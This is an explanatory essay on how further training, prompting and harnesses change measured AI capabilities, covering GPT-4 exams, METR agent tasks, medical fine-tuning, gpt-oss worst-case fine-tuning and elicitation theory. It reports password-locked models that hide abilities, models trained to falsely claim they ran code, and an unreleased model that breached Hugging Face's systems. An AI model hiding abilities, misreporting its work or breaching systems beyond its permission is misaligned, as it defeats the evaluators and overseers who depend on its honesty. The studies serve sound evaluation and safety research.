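Further training changes a model's weights, unlike a new prompt or harness. Two results for OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023 and 2024, seem to conflict on how much this affects scores. Post-training raised the model's average score on multiple-choice exams by 0.3 percentage points, but it raised the success rate on tasks the model had to carry out on a computer from 5% to 30%. The reasons for this apparent conflict apply to any comparison of a model before and after training.

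### GPT-4's exams before and after post-training

OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams and exam sections. One was the base model, which had only been pretrained, and the other had also been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training strengthens the kinds they prefer. Each prompt began with solved questions in a similar format, including explanations. The model then wrote its own explanation and chose a letter.

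The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. OpenAI took this as a sign that post-training does not substantially change what the base model can do. But 13 of the individual scores rose and 15 fell, and these changes largely offset each other in the average.

| Exam (number of questions) | Base model | Post-trained model | Change in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry (60) | 58.3% | 71.7% | +8 |
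| AMC 12 mathematics (25) | 20.0% | 32.0% | +3 |
| GRE Quantitative (40) | 57.5% | 67.5% | +4 |
| SAT Writing (44) | 90.9% | 84.1% | −3 |
| AP Calculus BC (45) | 66.7% | 57.8% | −4 |
| AP Microeconomics (30) | 90.0% | 76.7% | −4 |

The last column shows that some of these changes amount to only a few questions. Ten points on GRE Quantitative is four questions. The 28 scores moved by an average of 5.5 points, up or down, and chance alone would produce an average of nearly six if it affected the two models' scores independently. It probably didn't, because both models answered the same questions, so some of the movement may be real. Among the falls, the most likely to be real is the drop from 77.9% to 74.7% on a medical self-assessment. It is smaller than the ten-point change on the GRE but harder to attribute to chance, because the test has 1,080 questions.

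An evaluator worried about chemical weapons would look at chemistry first. Scores rose on both chemistry exams, by a combined 15 questions out of 120. A gain that large would happen by chance about one time in 40, but with so many subjects, one such gain is unsurprising. The exams are good evidence that post-training left the average score nearly unchanged (the uncertainty is about 1.5 points), but they reveal little about its effect on any single subject.

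### METR's agent tasks

In 2024, METR tested agents, which are models that repeatedly choose an action, carry it out with a tool and look at the result. METR wanted to know how much safety margin an evaluation should leave for later improvements made by the developer or by someone who has stolen the weights. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, including repairing faulty servers, building a simple web service, solving programming puzzles and answering questions using a web browser. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point success rates had levelled off.

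METR first changed the weights, from the base model to the first released GPT-4 and then to the June 2023 update, while keeping a simple harness with only command-line and Python tools. It then kept the June weights and improved the harness in three stages. It switched to OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls, then added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at every step and let a reward model choose among them. The reward model was another copy of GPT-4 that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

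The base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks (±2 points) and the June model on 30% (±6). METR found that replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate harness produced about the same gain, though this comparison is a rougher measure than the compute-equivalent gain. All of METR's own improvements together brought the success rate to 38% (±6).

METR reports that the last gain, of 8 points, was not statistically significant. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the margin of error on the gain would be ±8.5 points, so the true gain could be anything from zero to about 16 points. METR tentatively concludes that it is not easy to make an agent dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it for such work.

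### Why the two results differ

A multiple-choice exam question suits a base model well when solved examples come before it. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and after five answered questions and a sixth question, the natural continuation is an answer. The model needs to recall a fact or work through a short problem, then write one letter.

An agent has to decide what to do next, write commands that the harness can read, notice when something has gone wrong and submit a result. A base model has had little practice at any of this, and small errors add up over many actions. Post-training could make the model much more reliable at writing usable commands without teaching it anything new about servers.

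Long sequences of actions can't be the whole explanation, though. By METR's weighting, about 60% of the test was question answering and reasoning. GPQA, whose science questions normally offer four options, made up a fifth of the test. If METR kept those options, a model that guessed at every GPQA question and failed everything else would have scored 5%, the same as the base model. It seems likely that the base model often failed to give a usable answer, even to the kinds of questions it could handle in an exam.

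OpenAI's exam comparison of the two versions left out written answers, where one would expect the same problem, because its way of collecting them probably favored a model that follows instructions. The 0.3 points therefore measure the effect of post-training on questions where following instructions hardly matters, while METR's 25 points measure it on tasks where a model can do almost nothing without following them. The trained models also differed slightly, as OpenAI's exam results come from a March 2023 version and METR's 30% comes from the June update, which had further training.

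Testers can infer little about how a model will perform after further training from a weak score on its base version. METR recommends fine-tuning a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before evaluating it for danger.

### Why METR's figures may be too high or too low

METR lists reasons for doubt in both directions. It chose tasks it expected to be the right difficulty for its agents, and it included some task families only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one task. This selection exaggerates the differences between agents of about that strength. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. A better prompt might have raised its 5% score and narrowed the gap, although developing that prompt would itself count as elicitation.

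Other choices may have led METR to underestimate the gains. The tasks did not specifically test dangerous abilities, and OpenAI had probably already trained GPT-4 on things closer to METR's tasks than to breaking into a network, so there could be more room for easy improvement on dangerous tasks. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which let it train the model on examples but did not give it full access to the weights. It also did not try some obvious techniques, such as training the model on demonstrations of people doing the tasks. METR expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

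The harness could also lower the score. Two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and an implementation of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest harness with the same weights. An outsider who had tested GPT-4 with one of those agents would have attributed a smaller gain to post-training.

### Large gains in small models

In some newer results too, training on a task raised the score by tens of points, partly because the model learned how to answer. Audex, for example, gained about 25 points in following exact instructions after its audio training. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small chat models on several tasks and compared their accuracy before and after.

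| Accuracy before → after (%) | Llama, 1B weights | Llama, 8B | Qwen3, 4B | Qwen3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 9.7 → 35.8 | 45.9 → 68.5 | 57.7 → 72.8 | 44.4 → 76.8 |
| Harder science, with reasoning | 26.1 → 55.4 | 48.1 → 74.1 | 29.5 → 75.3 | 23.7 → 77.7 |
| School science, one-letter answers | 19.3 → 68.6 | 76.4 → 85.6 | 78.2 → 86.9 | 86.4 → 91.0 |
| Reading, yes-or-no answers | 42.1 → 87.3 | 72.0 → 90.8 | 87.2 → 90.1 | 87.3 → 91.3 |

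Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. The smallest Llama got 42.1% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get about 50%. The larger Qwen3 model started behind the smaller one in both mathematics and harder science. These models were probably giving answers in a form that the marking program could not detect. Vishnubhotla and colleagues acknowledge that slight differences in format may have led them to underestimate performance. Where that happened, part of the gain came from the model learning to format its answers correctly.

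The "after" scores may also be slightly too high because of how they were selected. For each model and task, the table reports the best score from 20 checkpoints, five from each of four training configurations, and the best of 20 scores is partly due to luck. Luck could account for part of the gains of three or four points, but not for a gain of 50.

### Medical models against their base models

If a base model's low score comes partly from a poor prompt, a better prompt should remove part of the apparent benefit of further training. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, using models trained further on medical text, mostly research articles. They used 13 sets of medical questions to compare seven medical text models with the general models they came from. They did the same for two models that also accept images.

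The researchers searched for the best prompt for each model separately. In the setting with three solved examples, they tried all 110 combinations of 11 prompt formats and 10 sets of examples on a validation set, then used the best one on the test questions. They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times to check whether the difference in accuracy was larger than chance would explain.

With three solved examples, the medical text models did significantly better than their base models in 12.1% of the comparisons, significantly worse in 38.2%, and tied in the rest. The two image models showed no consistent improvement either. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the general models may already have learned much of this material, because common pretraining collections include articles from PubMed, the medical database that supplied most of the extra training text.

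The study's results depended heavily on how the models were compared. Without solved examples, the medical text models won 70.5% of the time when both models used the prompt that suited the medical one and any advantage in accuracy counted as a win. They won 9.4% of the time when each model had its own prompt and only statistically significant advantages counted.

The drop from 70.5% to 9.4% exaggerates how much of the benefit disappeared, because the win rate expected by chance differs between the two counts. When every difference counts as a win or a loss, a medical model exactly as good as its base would win half the time. Under the significance test, it would win only about 2.5% of the time. So the medical models went from winning somewhat more often than chance to winning slightly more often than chance. The prompts account for only part of that change.

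Results also varied between models. When the prompt contained three examples, BioMistral-7B beat its base model on 46.2% of the question sets and lost on none, although both were weak models. BioMedGPT-LM-7B lost to its base model on 92.3%. OpenBioLLM-70B won more often than it lost when the prompt contained examples and lost more often when it didn't, so whether further training helps or hurts can depend on the prompt.

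*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) extends the study with questions about clinical notes. It again finds that most of the medical text models do not consistently beat their base models on medical knowledge. The same team wrote both versions, so this is not an independent replication. Neither version tests long written advice to patients, where medical training might help more.

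### When fine-tuning makes answers unreadable

Many of the medical models' losses may have little to do with medicine, because further training often seems to have harmed their ability to state an answer more than their ability to choose one. In the results above, the models wrote their answers freely, and Jeong and colleagues marked a reply as wrong if it was ambiguous or merely repeated the options. They also tested the models when they could produce only one of the option letters. With three examples in the prompt, this restriction reduced the share of significant losses from 38.2% to 14.7%, while the share of wins hardly changed (12.1% and 11.2%).

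The 2026 experiments with small models produced a more extreme case. Training on school science questions taught the models to reply with a single letter, and the Qwen3 models also did this for requests that weren't multiple choice. Vishnubhotla and colleagues gave the fine-tuned models 1,840 harmful requests and used another model, Meta's Llama Guard 3, to classify each reply as safe or unsafe. It classified many of the one-letter replies as unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone do harm.

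After training on harmless science questions, the share of replies judged unsafe rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for the smaller Qwen3 model with the best accuracy on school science, and from 6.8% to 35.8% for the larger one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues think the models had become less capable rather than less safe, and that the judge marked the resulting replies as unsafe, probably because it had never been trained to handle them.

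Those tests measure a tendency, but the same fault would distort a capability evaluation in the other direction. If a test of dangerous knowledge requires written explanations, a model that answers every question with "B" will score close to zero, whatever knowledge it has. The evaluator could wrongly record that fine-tuning had removed the knowledge.

Even when the replies make sense, the choice of judge can reverse a result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used a second judge, which checked only whether the model had complied with the request. They applied both judges to models trained on general instructions, which still wrote in full sentences. Between the first and last rounds of training, the smallest Llama's share of harmful replies fell while its share of compliant replies rose. A model can comply harmlessly, for example by explaining why something is dangerous, so both judges may have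 been right.

The choice of questions had a similar effect. After training on school mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Llama looked much safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of a fine-tuned model's replies, which is how improbable another language model finds the text. If perplexity is high, the replies may be incoherent and a judge's verdicts on them may be worthless. They also suggest rewriting the test in the format the model has learned, as the letters-only version did for the medical models.

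Protecting a model's safety training during fine-tuning can also lower its scores. One method, SafeLoRA, adjusts the new weights to preserve the original safety training. Its safest version cut the 8-billion-weight Llama's mathematics accuracy from 68.5% to 49.7%, though a version chosen for accuracy lost less than a percentage point. On the larger Qwen3 model, the version chosen for accuracy scored 81.6%, compared with 76.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. A developer who adds such protection can't assume that earlier capability results still hold.

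### The worst case for an open-weight model

Refusals also make a capability score hard to interpret, and they matter most for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and train further. In an OpenAI study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how capable the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b could become in biology and hacking if someone deliberately fine-tuned it for harm. They could not tell this from tests of the released version alone, which scored zero on one set of long biology questions because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version scored above the experts' level of about 20% on the same questions.

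The fine-tuned gpt-oss was compared mainly with o3, and the biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, require stronger safeguards. In biology, "High" means that a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four further tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. One of those tests normally includes laboratory pictures, but gpt-oss reads only text, so all the models answered just the 101 questions that needed no image.

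Fine-tuning hardly changed the hacking scores. Scores on professional-level competition problems rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Every model scored 0% in simulated networks unless it received hints. Further attempts to raise the hacking scores added no more than four points. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised, because the released model had already been trained extensively as an agent, and most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. This agrees with METR's finding for GPT-4 that a model already trained for such work is hard to improve much further.

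Wallace and colleagues also examined whether releasing gpt-oss would make more capable biology models available than already existed. They compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese developers. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four, but on most tests one of the others scored close to the released version. On SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned model was only about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model with a web browser. The other models had no comparable fine-tuning and would probably have scored higher with it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the tests and had caught up enough that gpt-oss no longer counted as a significant advance.

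OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field. The margin is uncertain. Wallace and colleagues warn that their training dataset was small and their tools simple, so a determined group might get more capability out of the model. They also tested a checkpoint from shortly before the final one, so their scores are not exactly comparable with the model card's.

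Outsiders can't check the conclusion against the threshold. METR (2025) reviewed the study's methods under a confidentiality agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. One recommendation was to publish clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. It said the decision also depends on other evidence, such as the available safeguards.

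METR's review also suggests that the verdict may have depended heavily on a single test. o3 had already beaten the expert level on three of four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, in which a model must find the error in a laboratory procedure. An early version of that test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. According to the model card, every model then scored below 42%, the median score of 19 scientists with doctorates.

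The study assumed an attacker with expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider better-resourced groups. METR's example of such a group is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights, which others could train further.

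## Whether later training reveals an ability or creates one

In the experiments of Vishnubhotla and colleagues, fine-tuning raised small models' scores by tens of points. A large gain from a little training can suggest that the model had the ability all along. The argument runs as follows:

1. A short training run carries too little information to install a skill.
2. After such a run, the model's score on a test rises sharply.
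3. So the skill was latent, meaning already in the weights, and the first evaluation underestimated the model.

Whether a model already had an ability is a separate question from whether an earlier evaluation was wrong. Suppose an evaluator reports that nobody with $1,000 to spend could get a model above 20% on a hacking test, and someone then gets it to 60% with $200 of training. The evaluator was wrong, whether the training revealed the skill or created it. If the evaluator had claimed only that the released weights score 20% with certain prompts, the report would still be correct, even if the model already had the skill.

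### Three meanings of "the model could already do it"

Saying that a model "has an ability" can mean that it succeeded on the test, that it would succeed if properly prompted, or that it would succeed after a small amount of further training.

Success on a test is a poor definition of ability. A model can have an ability and still fail because of a bad prompt. It can also succeed without the ability. A model told to answer every question with "Paris" will correctly name the capital of France, and a model that has memorised the test will do well until the questions change.

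The second meaning resembles an old idea in philosophy that a person can swim if she would swim if she tried, even when she isn't swimming. Models have no obvious counterpart to trying, but a tester can check whether their answers are aimed at the task. If a model is adding two numbers, its answer should change when one of the numbers changes and stay the same when only the wording changes. The tester sets aside answers that fail this check, including refusals, and asks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest with at least one prompt and set of tools. If few answers are left, there isn't much evidence about whether the model has the ability.

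The third meaning is looser because training changes the weights. If a model is identified by its weights, the model that succeeds after training is a different one. A sleeping Greek speaker and a gifted linguist who has never studied Greek can both speak Greek in some sense, but the linguist would first have to learn it.

Two models might both fail a test at first, with one needing ten training examples to pass and the other a million. Whether training revealed or created the ability in each model depends on which meaning of "ability" is used.

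| Meaning | Needs ten examples | Needs a million examples |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeded on the test | No | No |
| It would succeed if properly prompted | Yes, if the examples also work in a prompt | No, unless a quite different prompt works |
| It would succeed after cheap training | Yes | Depends on the cost of the examples |

Computing may cost little, even for the million examples. Training takes roughly 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens) operations. For a model with 8 billion weights and a million examples of 500 tokens each, that is 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 17 hours on one processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The examples may cost almost nothing if they are already public or another model can write them, but they cost $20 million if experts have to write them at $20 each. A model could therefore have the ability in the third sense for someone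 who owns the data and lack it for everyone else.

### How much information a few examples carry

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model learns from fine-tuning. They start from how surprising the model finds each correct answer. If it gave that answer a probability p, the surprise is −log₂ p bits, so an answer given 25% costs 2 bits and one given 80% costs 0.32. The excess description length (EDL) adds up how much more surprised the model was during training than it is at the end:

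```
EDL = sum over examples i = 1 … n of
      (surprise at answer i just before training on it
       − average surprise of the finished model on new examples)
```

Two models can have the same scores before and after training but very different EDLs. Suppose both guess among four options before training and give the correct answer a probability of 80% afterward. If one makes the whole improvement after its first example, its EDL is 2 − 0.32 = 1.68 bits. If the other improves steadily over 1,000 examples, its EDL is about 840 bits. The first model has almost certainly been shown which of its existing abilities to use, while the second may have learned something new. Training on random answers gives an EDL of about zero, because nothing in them helps with new questions.

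A few bits of information can be enough if the model only has to choose among things it can already do. Donoway and colleagues give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", which could reasonably be answered with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". One example shows which kind of answer the tester wants. The answers to ten four-option questions carry at most 20 bits, which could select one of about a million alternatives that a model already distinguishes but are too few to encode organic chemistry.

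The paper overstates how much one answer can reveal. Suppose 1,024 rules are equally likely and only one predicts "yes" for a certain question. A "yes" then eliminates 1,023 rules and supplies 10 bits, but the chance of getting a "yes" is only 1 in 1,024. Averaged over the possible answers, a yes-or-no reply supplies at most one bit about the rule, although Donoway and colleagues write that it can supply more.

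EDL also counts only the answers, but the questions affect the weights too. A model might therefore learn more from ten long documents with one-word answers than EDL measures.

Experiments support the distinction between eliciting and teaching. When the researchers first taught a model a skill it lacked, such as multiplication in a particular notation, a later task that used the skill behaved like elicitation, and the change appeared with about 10 to 100 times less information. *Bits That Count*, which applies EDL to arithmetic, reading, science questions and multi-step reasoning, reports that a few bits in a single example can in many cases bring out much of a model's best performance. Teaching a skill to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

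So the first step of the argument is reasonable when a broad skill is wholly absent, but it fails when the model lacks only one small part of a skill. For example, a model might get each of nine steps in a ten-step procedure right 99% of the time, but the tenth only 5% of the time because it doesn't know one temperature. It would complete the procedure 4.6% of the time (0.99⁹ × 0.05). If a few examples taught it the temperature and raised the tenth step to 99%, it would complete the procedure 90% of the time. The training would carry very little information and raise the score sharply, but it would teach the model a new fact as well as reveal its existing ability to do the other nine steps.

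### What a hundred trained weights can do

Researchers can also limit the information in a training run by limiting how many weights it may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to 50% of the difference in performance between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of weights recovered 95%. If full fine-tuning raised a score from 30 to 70, the smaller runs would reach at most 50 and the larger ones about 68.

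One hundred 16-bit weights hold at most 200 bytes, about two sentences of plain text. That seems too little to contain a skill, so the model must already have had most of what the skill requires. The 95% result is weaker evidence of latent ability, because ten thousand weights hold up to 20,000 bytes, or about 3,000 words, and a useful procedure can fit in that space.

Both figures are also fractions of what full fine-tuning achieved. If full fine-tuning mainly taught a model how to present its answers, changing a few weights could recover nearly all the gain, but that result would not be evidence about harder skills.

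A control helps separate what was already in the model from what training added. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used one to study tendencies. The team trained a small set of weights added to Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on examples of three bad behaviors: falsely claiming to have run code, lashing out at the user, and recommending hard drugs. An earlier search had found prompts that trigger the false claims but none that trigger the other two behaviors. When training could change only 5% of the added weights, the false claims reached 64% of the level produced by training all of them, and the other two behaviors reached 0%. When training could change all the added weights, the difference disappeared.

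An evaluator who had run only the full training would have had no reason to treat the three behaviors differently, and the same could happen with capabilities. Improvement on a skill after training is better evidence of a latent ability if a comparable skill that the model is known to lack does not improve under the same limits.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

Evaluators normally don't know what abilities a model has, so when they fail to bring one out, they can't tell whether their method was inadequate or the model lacks the ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes a way around this. Researchers train a model to use some of its abilities only when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They can then try to recover the full performance without the password, knowing what score to aim for.

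In a talk about the study *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, the speaker reports that eight examples restored most of the original performance on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, took more examples because each answer gives the model only about one token to learn from. Eight worked solutions of 300 tokens each would provide 2,400 tokens. The number of examples is therefore a poor measure of a training run's length.

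*The Elicitation Game* added a second way of hiding abilities, designed to be harder to undo, and compared several methods of recovering them. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered abilities hidden in either way, but activation steering, which alters the numbers inside a model while it runs, did not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability hidden in the second way. Combining methods generally helped, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it.

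The coding result shows how wide the gap can be between what prompts could bring out and what testers find. By design, a prompt containing the password worked, so the models could write the code in the second sense, but the testers' prompts still failed. An evaluator's report that no prompt worked covers only the prompts the evaluator tried.

These experiments test tools for finding latent abilities but don't estimate how common such abilities are. The researchers used training to hide a fully formed ability, so further training may simply have reversed that. If pretraining left an ability half-formed, there may be no complete version to restore. The fact that a short run can restore a hidden ability also doesn't rule out that a run of the same length could create a small new one.

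### When the model learns the test

A score can also rise because training taught the model how the test works. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, using 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights. They use "training on the test task" to mean choosing training data with knowledge of the test, for instance by including many multiple-choice questions. They consider this acceptable or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test's own questions, which is cheating.

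The team compared models trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to describe such practices in their reports. To allow for differences in training compute, they fitted this curve:

```
accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN
```

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the training compute, c is the point where scores begin to rise above guessing, and α is the slope after that. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

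Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each kind of task. The older models improved much more, some of them starting from chance level, and the newer models' lead became small and statistically insignificant. Training only the older models on such data also gave them a lead over their untrained versions that was roughly as large as the newer models' original lead.

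The result for MMLU fits the idea of latent ability fairly well. The fine-tuning data consisted of about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. It probably taught the older models some facts, but seems unlikely to have taught them most of what they needed for a test covering dozens of subjects. They more likely learned to answer with the right letter. Two other tests, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag (common sense), further support this. Newer models had no unusual lead when the tests were scored in the standard way, by the probability a model assigned to each complete answer. The lead appeared when the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, an effect that memorising the questions would not explain.

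The evidence is less clear for GSM8K. The models trained three times on mathematics data containing about 600,000 examples and 200 million tokens. That is close to the million-example case above, and it could have taught the models mathematics as well as revealing what they already knew. The comparison between old and new models is the same either way, because it requires only that all models end up similarly prepared.

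Learning a format and eliciting a latent ability both usually produce a sharp rise early in training. Donoway and colleagues therefore advise scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. They also describe how new learning can produce a sharp rise later on. Suppose a task uses 100 concepts and a model can't do it reliably until it has seen an example of each. If the examples arrive at random, it will need about 519 on average to see all 100, because the last few concepts take a long time to turn up. Scores could stay low for hundreds of examples and then climb quickly. An evaluator can therefore infer little about an ability's origin from a sharp rise without also knowing when in training it occurred.

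Training can also teach a model shortcuts, such as choosing the longest option because it is often correct. Its score then rises even though the model has neither gained nor revealed the skill the test is meant to measure. New questions where the shortcut doesn't work would expose this.

### Abilities that depend on the format

Even if a short training run does reveal an ability, it may do so for only one kind of question. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when, during pretraining, a model became able to retrieve facts in six formats, including completing a sentence, answering an open question, choosing among options and judging whether a statement is true. For each format, the study took facts the model could already retrieve in another format and checked whether it could also retrieve them in this one by the expected point in training.

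In multiple choice, 72.3% of the facts had appeared, compared with 49.7% for open questions and 31.9% for sentence completion. Asking for the wrong option instead of the right one lowered the multiple-choice figure to 41.9%. Recognising an answer may be easier than producing one, and guessing may have raised the multiple-choice figure. Even so, a model that can use a fact to answer one kind of question may not be able to use it for another.

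This limits what an evaluator can conclude from fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions. If the training raises a biology score from 30% to 70%, the model has some relevant knowledge, but it may still be unable to use it to write a procedure or work out why an experiment failed. An evaluator can also underestimate what a model knows, as with the models that had learned to reply to everything with a single letter.

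In a more encouraging result from the talk on password-locked models, unlocking one part of a hidden ability also unlocked others. But those models had a single lock covering abilities that were already complete. When a model has picked up knowledge from different texts and in different formats, recovering part of it may not recover the rest.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

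The training runs described so far showed models the correct answers. Reinforcement learning instead works from the model's own attempts, so it can't reward a solution the model never produces. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training adds reasoning ability or only makes the model succeed more often on problems it could already sometimes solve.

One test is to compare pass@k scores from before and after training. Suppose training raises the model's success rate on a problem from 2% to 60%. The single-attempt score rises by 58 points, but the original model would almost certainly have solved the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Training has made the model far more reliable on a problem it could already solve. Training may even leave the model unable to solve some problems, if it learns to rely on one approach and stops trying others that occasionally worked. In that case,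 the original model would score higher when both had enough attempts.

Training could also build up to problems that the original model almost never solves. If a problem needs two techniques, and the model independently applies each correctly 1% of the time, it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, too rarely for most training runs to reward. If the model first practises each technique on easier problems and becomes 90% reliable at both, it will solve the combined problem 81% of the time. Someone who thinks reinforcement learning adds ability can point out that the model could hardly combine the techniques before, while someone who disagrees can reply that it already did so once in 10,000 attempts.

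Part of the dispute is therefore about how many attempts should count. With no limit, almost every ability would count as latent, because a language model usually gives every possible output some tiny probability. A program that picked 100 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write any particular 100-token solution once in 10⁵⁰⁰ attempts, and nobody would call that an ability. The number of attempts therefore needs a limit, just as elicitation needs a budget. Testers also have to allow for successes they haven't observed, because a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a true success rate of about 1%.

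Lucky guesses are also a problem. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random has about a 63% chance of giving the right answer at least once in 1,000 attempts. To count real solutions, testers have to check the reasoning or use problems whose answers are hard to guess, such as proofs and programming tasks with thorough tests.

The argument from information doesn't settle this dispute. Marking an attempt right or wrong gives at most one bit of information on average, and only about 0.01 bits when the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, so reinforcement learning is slow when successes are rare. But the first step of the argument covers only short runs, and long runs can include millions of attempts. Donoway and colleagues limit their analysis to supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on given answers, and say that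 extending it to reinforcement learning will take more work.

Comparing one score from before training with one from after doesn't show whether the training revealed an ability or created one. Either explanation fits the gains that Mistral's model made on image questions and that GPT-4 made on METR's agent tasks.

### Does the origin of an ability matter for risk?

For a safety decision, the cost of obtaining an ability seems to matter more than its origin. Someone who wants to misuse a model gets the same help from $200 of training whether the training reveals a skill or creates one. The definition of capability as the best score within a budget is consistent with this, because any training the tester does counts toward the budget.

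Besides computing, further training requires access to the weights or a fine-tuning service, suitable examples, and time for failed attempts. In the ten-step procedure above, training the model on the missing temperature would take almost no computing, but it might take an expert to discover that the temperature was the problem.

*Bits That Count* argues instead that a model that has a dangerous ability but has lacked the right prompt to show it poses a very different risk from one without the ability. Donoway and colleagues explain that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, while the barrier to teaching a new one is higher and more predictable. Much of this is a difference in the resources required, which an evaluator who looks only at resources would already take into account.

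The objection about predictability is stronger. An evaluator knows only how much effort the method used in the test took, and an easier method may exist. Suppose two models each needed 10,000 training examples to pass a test for a dangerous ability, but one had the ability all along and the other had to learn it. Someone may later find a prompt that works as well as training on the first model, and anyone could then reuse it. A short prompt is much less likely to work on the second, because it would have to supply what the model doesn't know. Blocking access to fine-tuning would therefore do more to prevent misuse of the second model.

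Whether training revealed an ability or created it matters to an evaluator because the answer is evidence about costs that nobody has measured yet. If an ability shows signs of being latent, such as a large gain from the first few examples that also appears in other formats, the test probably overestimates what a determined user would have to spend to bring it out.

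## When to test a model and how much margin to leave

Later prompts, tools or training can raise a model's score, so an evaluator has to decide when to test and how far below a danger threshold the score should be. This safety margin has to cover later improvements by the developer and, as METR (2024) points out, by anyone who steals the weights. It has to cover the developer's improvements only until the next test, but it has to cover improvements to a stolen copy for as long as anyone keeps using it.

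### What a test misses at each stage

Tests during training can show a developer that a model is becoming dangerous before anyone relies on it. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests running general benchmarks to notice when a model, in training or in use, overtakes the best existing one. But tests of an unfinished model predict the finished model's capabilities poorly, as METR's agent tests of GPT-4 showed.

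A model can cause harm before its release to customers, while the developer's staff are using it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes how an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so a test scheduled for the release would have come too late. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says the incident made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review process that comes before internal deployment.

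Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to go further and require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before they begin training it or deploy it internally. Before training there are no weights to test, so an assessment at that stage would have to rely on forecasts from earlier models.

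Thorough evaluations usually take place shortly before release, when the developer has a release candidate (the version it intends to ship) and still has time to add safeguards or delay. However, the developer may keep training the model while the testers work, so that customers receive a different checkpoint from the one tested. Testing the final weights avoids this but leaves little time to act on a bad result.

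Only tests after release can include methods that nobody had invented when the model came out. By then, users may already have found them.

Few teams could test thoroughly at all of these stages. UK AISI has instead piloted three tiers of testing. Light, automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they find something worrying, testers spend another week or two on elicitation designed for that model. A large jump in capability leads to several weeks of work by specialists, sometimes including a trial of whether people do better with the model's help. The light tests are the weak point because their poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless, and the later tiers never examine the models they miss. AISI considers it an open question how far results from one tier can substitute for results from the next.

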